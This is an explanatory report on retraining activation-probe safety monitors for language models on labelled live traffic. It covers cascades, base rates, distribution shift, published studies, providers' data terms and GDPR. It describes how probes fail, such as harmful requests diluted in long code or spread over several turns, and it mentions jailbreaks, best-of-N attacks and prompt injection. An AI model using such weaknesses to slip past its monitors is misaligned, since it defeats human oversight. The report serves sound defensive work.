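# Retraining activation probes on live user traffic labelled by language models

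## Activation probes, and why live traffic enters their training

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model while the model processes text. Developers use probes to score how likely a conversation is to be harmful, for instance because a user wants help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. If the score is high, the system blocks the answer or examines the conversation more closely. Developers usually start by training a probe on curated data, which consists of prompts written by people or other models, with labels known from how the prompts were made. After deployment, the probe is applied to live traffic, the conversations that real users have with the model, and these differ from the curated prompts. One remedy is to sample some of these conversations, have a language model or human reviewers label them, and retrain the probe with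 them.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for the token, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and it carries information about the token and the text before it. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, can detect a property of the text, such as harmful intent, to the extent that the property corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors.

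The simplest classifier is linear. For an activation x it computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as x, w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An exchange (a user's input together with the model's response) has many tokens, so the probe has to combine many scores into one. In the standard version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe averages w·x over all tokens, adds b and applies the sigmoid. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system acts.

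Training finds the w and b that give harmful examples high scores and benign ones low scores. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with y = 1 for a harmful example and y = 0 for a benign one. It grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model stays fixed during training.

Probe designs differ in which layers they use and which text they score. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use one layer from the middle of the model and score only the user's input. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic join the activations of all layers into one vector and score the response token by token as the model writes it, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

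Probes need little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations while answering, so only the multiplication by w remains. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the number of operations for an open model with 46 layers and activations of length 4,096. A probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A developer can therefore run a probe on every token of every conversation, which is hard to justify for a second language model.

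### Counting errors when harmful requests are rare

The difficulty is that few conversations are harmful. In a hypothetical random sample of 100,000 exchanges from live traffic, 50 of them harmful, the prevalence (the share of exchanges that are harmful) is 0.05%. A probe with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 1% of the benign ones, which gives the following counts.

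| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign | about 1,000 | about 98,950 | 99,950 |

The probe flags about 1,045 exchanges, just over 1% of the total, and only 45 of them are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is about 4%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than twenty, to 0.045%.

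The same probe would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Precision depends on the prevalence of harmful prompts, as does the number of users the system interrupts by mistake, whereas recall and false positive rate do not. Kramár and colleagues account for this when choosing a threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

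Both rates in the example are plausible. Kramár and colleagues' baseline linear probe missed 13.69% of short cyberattack prompts and flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts. Published figures give only a rough sense of scale for the assumed prevalence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, from replayed ChatGPT conversations with automatic labels, that about 0.0086% of conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy and 0.07% would violate the policy on disallowed sexual content. These figures count unsafe answers rather than harmful requests, and OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues report that their full system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. This matches the assumed prevalence only by coincidence, because a flag rate counts correct and mistaken flags together and so does not establish prevalence.

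A probe with 4% precision can still be useful if its flags trigger a second check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, a probe that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a classifier that needs more, typically a language model. In the running example, the second classifier would read 1,045 exchanges instead of 100,000. Suppose it confirms all 45 harmful ones and wrongly upholds 5% of the benign ones. The system then acts on about 95 exchanges, nearly half of them harmful. The five harmful exchanges that scored below the probe's threshold never reach the second classifier, so a developer has reason to set that threshold low and tolerate many escalations.

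Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that their system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and consults a language model when it is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash consulted on 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The language model is needed less often because suspicious material is rare. This also applies outside misuse detection. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, reports that a cascade cut calls to the language model by about 97%.

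### How live traffic differs from curated prompts

Curated prompts tend to be short and to the point. A security expert writing a training example puts the harmful request in a sentence or two, and writes the benign examples with the same subject in mind. Real users paste in source code, contracts and error logs, continue conversations over many turns, and mostly ask about things unrelated to the danger the probe is meant to detect.

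Length alone can make an averaging probe miss harmful content. Suppose that harmful tokens score +5 and all others −3 before the sigmoid. In a prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, the average is +1 and the probe reports a probability of 0.73. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear in a conversation of 10,000, the average falls to −2.92 and the probability to 0.05. Kramár and colleagues found this pattern when they placed harmful cyber requests before, after or between large bodies of code. Their baseline probe missed 99.13% of these attacks, compared with 13.69% of short ones. It also missed 63.32% of attacks that unfolded over several turns. The test conversations were constructed, so these figures don't measure how often the probe fails on real users' conversations. Changing the probe's design can also reduce such failures without more representative data. A redesigned probe that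 scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score missed 3.03% of the long attacks after training only on short and multi-turn prompts.

A probe also learns whatever separates the two classes in its training set, whether or not that relates to harm. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for a related task, detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. On the standard evaluation, the text's length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any access to the model. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) They then added harmless counterparts to the training data, both the same conversations without the injection and innocent text in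 the format of an injection. With no other change, false alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six open models, in applications that the training data covered. Because they constructed the added examples for this purpose, the result supports using better negatives in general, and live traffic is one source of them.

The most difficult negatives, called hard negatives, are benign exchanges that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in a set independent of the training data. A threshold set on one dataset also failed to carry over to another.

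*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a probe can fail: a loss of ranking, where harmful text no longer scores above benign text; a loss of calibration, where the scores no longer mean what they did; and a misplaced threshold. Its experiments show that a change in the input can spoil the calibration and threshold while leaving the ranking intact. In that case, a developer needs only enough labelled traffic to set a new threshold. If the ranking is lost, the probe needs new weights, and so new training data.

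Public collections of chats can stand in for a developer's live traffic only up to a point, because only the developer's own logs record how its particular users behave. The best known collection is WildChat, whose creators gave people access to OpenAI models and recorded the conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one text classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Rates of misbehaviour estimated from WildChat correlated with those in OpenAI's production traffic but predicted them only loosely.

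The mix of prompts in those logs varies by time, user group and region, so *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) divides WildChat along all three lines. The later WildChat-4.8M release has huge spikes in daily conversations, and much of its late material is templated text rather than typed conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, discarded 677,000 conversations from 3,099 anonymised internet addresses and kept 2.5 million. A random sample of raw logs can therefore contain a lot of output from a single script.

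### The retraining cycle

Before retraining a probe on live traffic, the developer determines which conversations the law and its own promises to users allow it to use, and removes personal details from them. It then samples from these conversations. If one exchange in 2,000 is harmful, as this report assumes, a random sample of 100,000 will contain only about 50 harmful exchanges. The developer may therefore also sample more heavily from places where harm is more likely, and record that it did so.

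Because labels cost money, the developer next selects the exchanges that would teach the probe most, such as those with scores close to the threshold. Human reviewers or a judge then label them. A judge is a language model that receives a policy in its prompt and answers whether an exchange violates it. Judges make mistakes, and because harmful exchanges are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than correct detections, as it can for the probe. If a judge with a 1% false positive rate labelled the whole assumed sample, it would mark about 1,000 benign exchanges as harmful, twenty times the true number of harmful ones. The developer therefore has to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them before training.

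The developer trains the new probe on the newly labelled traffic and on curated data, which still supplies most of the harmful examples. This produces a new w, b and threshold. Before replacing the old probe, the developer tests the new one on exchanges not used in training, and may also run it in shadow deployment, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them.

The cycle repeats because both users and models change. A new model computes different activations, so OpenAI trains separate probes for each model. It is less clear how much worse an old probe performs on a new model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that, in four model families, probes from a base model ranked prompts about as well on two of its successors as on the base model, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

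Most of this procedure is older than language models. Email providers have long trained spam filters on messages that recipients mark as junk, and retrained them as spammers changed their wording. Social media companies let classifiers score posts, send doubtful ones to human moderators and add the moderators' decisions to the training data. The cascade comes from computer vision, where Viola and Jones used one in 2001 to discard most of an image with little computation before examining the rest. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten spam emails and found that adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of one for each spam email, raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. This is encouraging for live traffic, which contains a lot of benign text and little harmful text, but the gain faded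 with 50 or more spam examples, and they note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Email recipients have good reason to report spam, but the person who knows that a chatbot request is harmful is usually the one who sent it, so at this scale a language-model judge has to supply most of the labels.

### What developers have disclosed

Google DeepMind has been the most open about training probes on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on random user traffic from one Google product, with personal information removed, and tested them on traffic from another. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Their use of traffic was narrower than the full cycle, because they treated the sampled traffic as benign in training. On the running assumption, treating every sampled exchange as benign would mislabel only 50 in 100,000, but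 correct labels matter most for those 50.

Anthropic trained its published probes on synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues used a larger classifier to give each training exchange a soft label, which is a probability of harm rather than a yes or no. They used live traffic only after training, to measure the finished system in shadow deployment. They list training data "more representative of production traffic" as one direction for future work.

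OpenAI followed in July 2026 with its own probes, which it calls activation classifiers, for GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate reasoning model checks it. The whole monitoring system reached a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on an evaluation set that includes borderline cases from production traffic. OpenAI does not say in its account of these safeguards what data it trained the classifiers on. It does say that it used production examples to train the model itself to refuse dangerous biology requests, but it describes that training as separate from the classifiers' training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, describes the safeguards of the next model, Astra, as building on the same classifiers, again without details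 of their training data.

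## Whether deployment data improves a probe

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have not reported how the same probe performed before and after retraining on live traffic. Outside researchers could make the comparison with public collections such as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds a million conversations with many different models, but no such study appears to have come out yet. Experiments so far have used existing datasets in place of deployment data. In all of them, examples from the target domain helped the probe, sometimes a great deal. But live traffic is hard to use because harmful exchanges are rare and many cases are doubtful, and the experiments mostly avoid both problems.

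### Adding samples from the target domain

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, came closest to the retraining cycle. Their probes are designed to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include not only harmful requests but also, for example, a patient's question about chest pain.

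To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one not, and then write messages that people in these situations might send. The messages varied in length, tone, style and language. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with a rating of 4 to 7 or low confidence. They used the remaining 8,000 or so messages to train probes that read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The attention probe, which did best in development, learns both how to score each token and how much weight to give it.

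They then tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and records of models using software tools. These texts were unlike the training data. For example, medical reports averaged nearly 800 tokens, while synthetic messages averaged about 100. The mean AUROC fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test messages to 0.916 on the six datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

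A probe can have an AUROC above 0.91 and still miss more than half of the positive examples, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the recall and the false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A developer looking for rare harmful exchanges mostly uses thresholds in that range. In the running example, which assumes 50 harmful exchanges in 100,000, a probe with the recall and false positive rate above would catch 21 or 22 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

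Four of the six datasets had a development split, a portion kept apart from the test examples, and McKenzie and colleagues used samples from these splits in place of deployment data. They drew equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes samples, up to 256 in all. They tested three ways of using the samples separately. They fine-tuned the probe trained on synthetic data on the samples for 20 more passes, trained a new probe on the samples alone, and trained another on the synthetic data and the samples together.

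Adding just 32 deployment samples, 16 of each class, improved the fine-tuned probe significantly. With more samples, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversations, previously the strongest monitor. McKenzie and colleagues plot the gain for up to 256 samples but give no figures in the text. The synthetic data remained useful throughout. A probe trained only on the deployment samples did far worse than the fine-tuned one when samples were few, and the gap narrowed with more samples but was still present at 256.

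Joint training performed slightly worse than fine-tuning, even though the researchers included each deployment sample five times to give it more weight. One possible reason is that deployment samples were still a small minority of the combined training set. Even with the repetition, 32 samples make up 2% of the set, and 256 samples make up 14%.

The probe's mistakes suggest what it may have learned from the samples. It classified a harmless message about walking through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also missed cases where the stakes depend on the setting. For example, a request for a stock price is routine in most conversations, but not when the model supplies live trading data to a financial company. Synthetic messages written without that company in mind are unlikely to cover such requests, but a few examples from the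 company's own traffic could.

These samples were much more convenient than live traffic. Each dataset covers one kind of text, so 32 samples describe it far better than 32 exchanges would describe everything people ask a general chatbot. Half of the samples were also positive. At the assumed prevalence of 0.05%, a developer sampling at random would have to label about 32,000 exchanges to find 16 harmful ones, and about 256,000 to find 128, the number of positives in the largest version. GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators in a small check. However, they covered only clear cases, because the researchers again removed everything in the middle of the scale, whereas live traffic includes ambiguous messages. Training on those might help more, because they show where the boundary between positives and negatives lies, or less, because their labels are less reliable.

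The four datasets were also relatively easy, and the attention probe averaged above 0.95 on them in development. The other two datasets had no development split. One of them, a set of social media posts about mental health, was the dataset on which the probe did worst relative to other monitors. Deployment samples might have helped most there. McKenzie and colleagues measured the gain from deployment samples only in AUROC, so it is unclear how much recall improved at a false positive rate of 1%.

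Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing's 2025 results allow an indirect comparison. Some of their probes on GPT-4o outperformed prompting, while McKenzie and colleagues needed deployment samples to achieve that. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Tillman and Mossing's use of real training data that was closer to their test data, and partly to their own heavily optimised prompt.

### What a missing source costs

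The reverse experiment removes one source from a training set built from many. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing 105,000 examples, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), instructions hidden in emails or tool results, and ordinary prompts. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and three other open models. Fomin trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The usual test instead splits all examples at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

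For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165. Six of the datasets have their own test sets, so accuracy can be compared for each.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
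| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, mostly benign | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, mostly benign | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, mostly benign | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The differences between the two columns suggest that a probe gains roughly 1 to 25 percentage points of accuracy when its training data include the source it will face. This estimate is rough because the columns use different samples of each dataset, and it assumes hundreds or thousands of labelled examples from the new source. A developer can't predict the gain from another model's results. When one set of attacks through tool results was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still detected 98.9% of them, while the probe on a small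 Qwen model detected none.

The Enron emails are the closest data in the table to live traffic, since they are all benign and nobody wrote them for a safety test. A probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them as malicious. When the training data included other Enron emails, the rate was 0.8%.

Some of this improvement may come from a shortcut. Because all the Enron emails are benign, a probe can score well by recognising the style of the collection, and would then also classify a harmful request written in that style as benign. The activations contain enough information for this, since a linear classifier could use them to identify an example's source dataset 89.1% of the time. The same problem can arise when a developer labels all sampled traffic as benign, as Kramár and colleagues did, and takes the harmful examples from curated data. The probe may then learn to distinguish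 live traffic from curated prompts. The 50 harmful exchanges in the assumed sample would discourage this shortcut, but only if someone finds them and labels them as harmful.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The gap persisted on datasets that contain both benign and malicious examples. Fomin also removed 14 dataset-dependent features from a variant of the probe built on more interpretable features, and the AUROC fell by only 0.001 because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. None of the seven used labelled examples from the missing dataset, which retraining on live traffic would supply.

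### More examples or more kinds of example

A developer could also collect more data of the kind it already has. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, trained probes that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, and tried them at two scales. They used an in-house Chinese dataset with 49 risk categories, generated a response to each prompt with a language model, and had Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's moderation model, label the exchanges. They do not describe the prompts as coming from users, so the study is not evidence about live traffic as such.

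With 10,000 training examples, Li and Xue's best design reached an F1 of 0.9495. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).) With the full training set of about 600,000 examples it reached 0.9746, so sixty times as much data roughly halved the gap to a perfect score. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the validation examples differed and the second figure is the best of seven probes on different layers. A bigger problem is that Qwen3Guard also labelled the validation examples, so F1 measures how closely the probe reproduces Qwen3Guard's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Li and Xue tested only an earlier design against human labels, so it remains unknown whether the extra 590,000 examples brought the probe any closer to human judgement.

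Cunningham and colleagues found that more examples did not improve their probe, so they trained it on about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges. They judged their probes by how many recorded jailbreak attempts got past them, using attempts from people whose work was not in the training data.

The two results are compatible if one separates two sources of error. Let a be the weights that a probe learns from a limited number of curated examples, c the weights it would learn from unlimited curated data, and v the best possible weights for live traffic. If L is the average loss on live traffic, then

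L(a) − L(v) = (L(a) − L(c)) + (L(c) − L(v)).

The first term on the right comes from the limited sample, and it shrinks towards zero as the developer adds curated examples. The second comes from the difference between curated data and live traffic, so more curated data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Li and Xue took their training and validation examples from the same dataset, so the second term was negligible, and their probe was a small neural network with more to learn than a linear one. Cunningham and colleagues tested their linear probe against attacks from outside its training data. The second term probably dominated by then, though they did not test this explanation.

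If so, a developer should look for examples that the training set does not yet cover. Fomin's results support this. Two of the 18 datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. The probe detected 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left only the tested dataset out of training, but 44.6% when he left out both. The other dataset had contributed at most 520 of the roughly 105,000 examples, about half a percent. More variety does not always help. Accuracy on a dataset of malicious emails, one of three datasets with hidden instructions, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also left out the other two.

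*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) makes a related argument about synthetic training data, and its experiments include McKenzie and colleagues' four datasets. Kale and Vishwanath also reduced false alarms by adding harmless counterparts, a kind of example the training set had lacked.

A few hundred live exchanges from varied users and tasks would probably improve a probe more than a very large random sample, because most of the random sample would repeat topics and formats that the probe already handles. No experiment has yet varied the number and variety of live exchanges separately, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

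### New weights or a new threshold

Deployment data can also teach a probe which requests its developer considers harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and tested on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The probes flagged requests for bikini wallpapers and for a love story in which the girl dies, although ToxicChat labels both harmless. They had learned WildGuardMix's standard, which differs from ToxicChat's. A developer with a more permissive policy could raise the threshold, but that would also let through harmful requests with similar scores. To make the probe score the two kinds of request differently, the developer needs examples labelled according to its own policy.

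Li and Xue improved a probe's F1 against human labels by changing only its threshold, not its weights. They applied the probe to 1,000 exchanges from BeaverTails, an English dataset, half of them unsafe according to human annotators. At the original threshold, the probe had a precision of 0.93 but a recall of only 0.35, which gives an F1 of about 0.50. They then chose the threshold that maximised F1, which lowered precision to 0.80 but raised recall to 0.79 and F1 to 0.795, close to the F1 of about 0.85 for two full moderation models.

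Changing the threshold seems easier than retraining, but the resulting precision of 0.80 depends on having equal numbers of safe and unsafe exchanges. At a recall of 0.79, that precision implies about 99 false alarms among the 500 safe exchanges, a false positive rate of 20%, compared with less than 3% at the original threshold. If the same probe screened the running example's assumed 100,000 exchanges, the new threshold would catch about 40 of the 50 harmful ones instead of 17 or 18, but false alarms would rise from about 2,600 to nearly 20,000.

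Retraining can give a probe a better curve of recall against false positives, whereas changing the threshold only moves the probe along its existing curve. To find out which is necessary, a developer can first set the threshold to give the highest false positive rate it will accept. This takes few labels, because random traffic is almost entirely benign. In the assumed sample of 100,000 exchanges, a threshold that flags 1% has a false positive rate between 0.95% and 1%, depending on how many of the 50 harmful exchanges it flags. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold would flag only 100 exchanges, and up to half of them could be harmful, so someone would have to check them.

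The developer then measures recall at this threshold on known harmful examples. If recall is sufficient, the developer can keep the old weights. Otherwise, no other threshold can meet both requirements, and the probe needs new weights or a different design. Fomin's probe had this problem when tested on datasets it wasn't trained on. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced false positives on benign prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, which is still high for live traffic, and lowered recall on indirect prompt injections from 66.7% to 53.1%.

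Fitting the new weights takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one GPU once they had stored the activations, and GPT-4o labelled each of their datasets in a few minutes. Most of the effort in using live traffic goes into protecting users' data, labelling enough exchanges to find the rare harmful ones, and testing the result.

A cascade can recover some of the computation spent on labelling, because a better probe sends fewer exchanges to the second classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Suppose that retraining halved this share without lowering recall, and that a judge's label took as much computation as one check by the second classifier. The retrained probe would then have to screen about 3.6 million exchanges to save the computation used to label 100,000. A large service handles that many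 within a day, but a small one might take months and would do better to adjust the threshold first. This calculation leaves out the harmful exchanges that the old probe missed and the second classifier therefore never checked. If some of those could help a user build a weapon, higher recall can justify retraining even when it saves no computation.

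## Which user conversations may be used, and how to protect them

Before sampling live traffic, a developer has to know whether its own terms and the law allow it to train on the conversations. This depends mostly on the type of account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treat personal accounts differently from business accounts, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no text.

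### What the companies' terms allow

People on Anthropic's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) can opt out of model training, but the opt-out does not cover conversations that Anthropic's systems flag for safety review. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the wording that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic separates flagged content from the user ID before using it to train internal safety classifiers, but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules against the user. Anthropic's consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?* also lists "training models for use by our Safeguards team" among the uses of flagged conversations, which would include training a probe.

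The exception covers only exchanges that the existing classifiers flag. In the running example, the first probe flagged about 1,045 of the assumed 100,000 exchanges. If all the users had opted out, Anthropic's terms would let it train on those but not on the rest, which include the five harmful exchanges that the probe missed. The developer could use the flagged exchanges to correct the probe's false alarms, but not to find its misses. For that, it needs a random sample of exchanges from users who allow training. This sample can be biased because those users may behave differently from the ones who opted out.

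Flagged text also stays in storage longer than a deleted chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for consumers, and Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged text from businesses.

| Traffic | May the company train a safety classifier on it? | How long it keeps the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer, training allowed | Yes | Up to 5 years in training pipelines, de-identified |
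| Anthropic consumer, opted out, not flagged | No | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic consumer, flagged | Yes, despite an opt-out | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic business | Only with the customer's permission | Usually 30 days for the API; up to 2 years if flagged |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs |
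| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not kept after processing, with narrow exceptions |

The default is reversed for business accounts. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic does not train on business conversations unless the customer sends feedback or gives permission. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for Claude for Work, a data protection term for a company that handles data only on its customer's instructions. A later policy creates some doubt because it lists flagged inputs and outputs among Anthropic's training sources without separating consumers from businesses. However, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, Anthropic promises never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission. A developer bound by both statements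 should follow the stricter one.

OpenAI makes a similar promise for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, to enforce its policies. A developer should ask customers before using their data on the grounds that a probe enforces policy and that the promise covers only the language models OpenAI sells. Customers are unlikely to read "train or improve OpenAI models" so narrowly. Consumers can turn off training on their conversations in ChatGPT's settings, as they can in Claude's.

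Google's terms in 2025 similarly allowed it to use prompts from the unpaid tier of the Gemini API, but not paying customers' prompts, to improve its products. Human reviewers could read the unpaid prompts. Reviewers also read some chats from the Gemini app. Google kept these for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

### Monitoring without keeping the text

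Under zero data retention, a provider deletes prompts and answers after processing the request. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

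Many customers objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. European data protection rules contain no general ban on keeping data for 30 days, although Willing says that storing the data violates them. Professional secrecy and client contracts are more likely obstacles.

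OpenAI sided with customers in August by previewing a zero-retention safety system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's logging requirement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI also plans an option to store it on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity but does not see the conversation. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires providers to report apparent cases.

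Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for Fable and Mythos models. Eligible customers could temporarily have zero retention while Anthropic introduced the new system.

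None of this gives either company labelled examples to train on. A provider may run its probe on a bank's conversations and receive an alert without having permission to retrain the probe on them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model after written notice. In the strictest form of this, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read flagged content, but the purpose is still to investigate misuse.

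### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including those whom a user merely mentions. It still applies to a conversation after the developer removes the user ID if the developer can link the conversation back to the user, or if the text itself reveals who wrote it. The GDPR treats such data as pseudonymised. Pseudonymisation lowers the risk but does not remove the developer's duties.

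Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5, a developer may use personal data only for the purposes it specified when collecting them, or for compatible ones. People write to a chatbot to get an answer, so training a probe is a further purpose. If the developer did not announce this purpose when it collected the data, it must consider, under Article 6(4), how closely the two purposes are related, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences of the new use, and the existing safeguards. Retraining a misuse detector is close to the purpose of keeping the service safe, so it is much easier to justify than giving the same conversations to a team that trains a shopping assistant.

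The developer also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one, but attackers are unlikely to consent to the use of their conversations for training, so developers tend to rely on another, legitimate interest. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this basis applies to AI models. The developer has to pass a three-step test.

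1. It must name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. Among the Board's examples are systems that detect fraudulent content and better threat detection in an information system, and a misuse probe is close to both.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the interest equally well. A developer could try synthetic data first and record where the probe still fails. The general evidence that a probe needs live traffic is still indirect.
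3. The interest must outweigh the effects on the people concerned. What they could reasonably expect matters, as do the sensitivity of the data and protective measures such as masking names or offering an unconditional opt-out.

Anthropic can re-link flagged content to accounts, which weighs against it in the third step. If a user's harmless chat triggers a false alarm, a training example with no link to their account intrudes on them less than one that could lead to a ban. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping enforcement records and training copies in separate systems with no common identifier, though this makes later deletion harder.

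Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists consent, legitimate interests and scientific research as its bases for model training. Research is not one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, but the GDPR makes it easier to reuse data for research that has proper safeguards. A company that retrains a product's safety filter every month would have to show that the retraining is research.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. To process these, a developer needs more than a legitimate interest. It needs explicit consent or another exception from a short list, and the people whom users mention have had no chance to consent. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that one sensitive item is enough to bring a mixed dataset under Article 9's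 prohibition if a company collects the dataset as a whole. Any large random sample of chatbot traffic will contain such items. A developer can filter out conversations about health, but this also removes many of the benign medical and biological questions that a probe for biological weapons most easily confuses with harmful ones.

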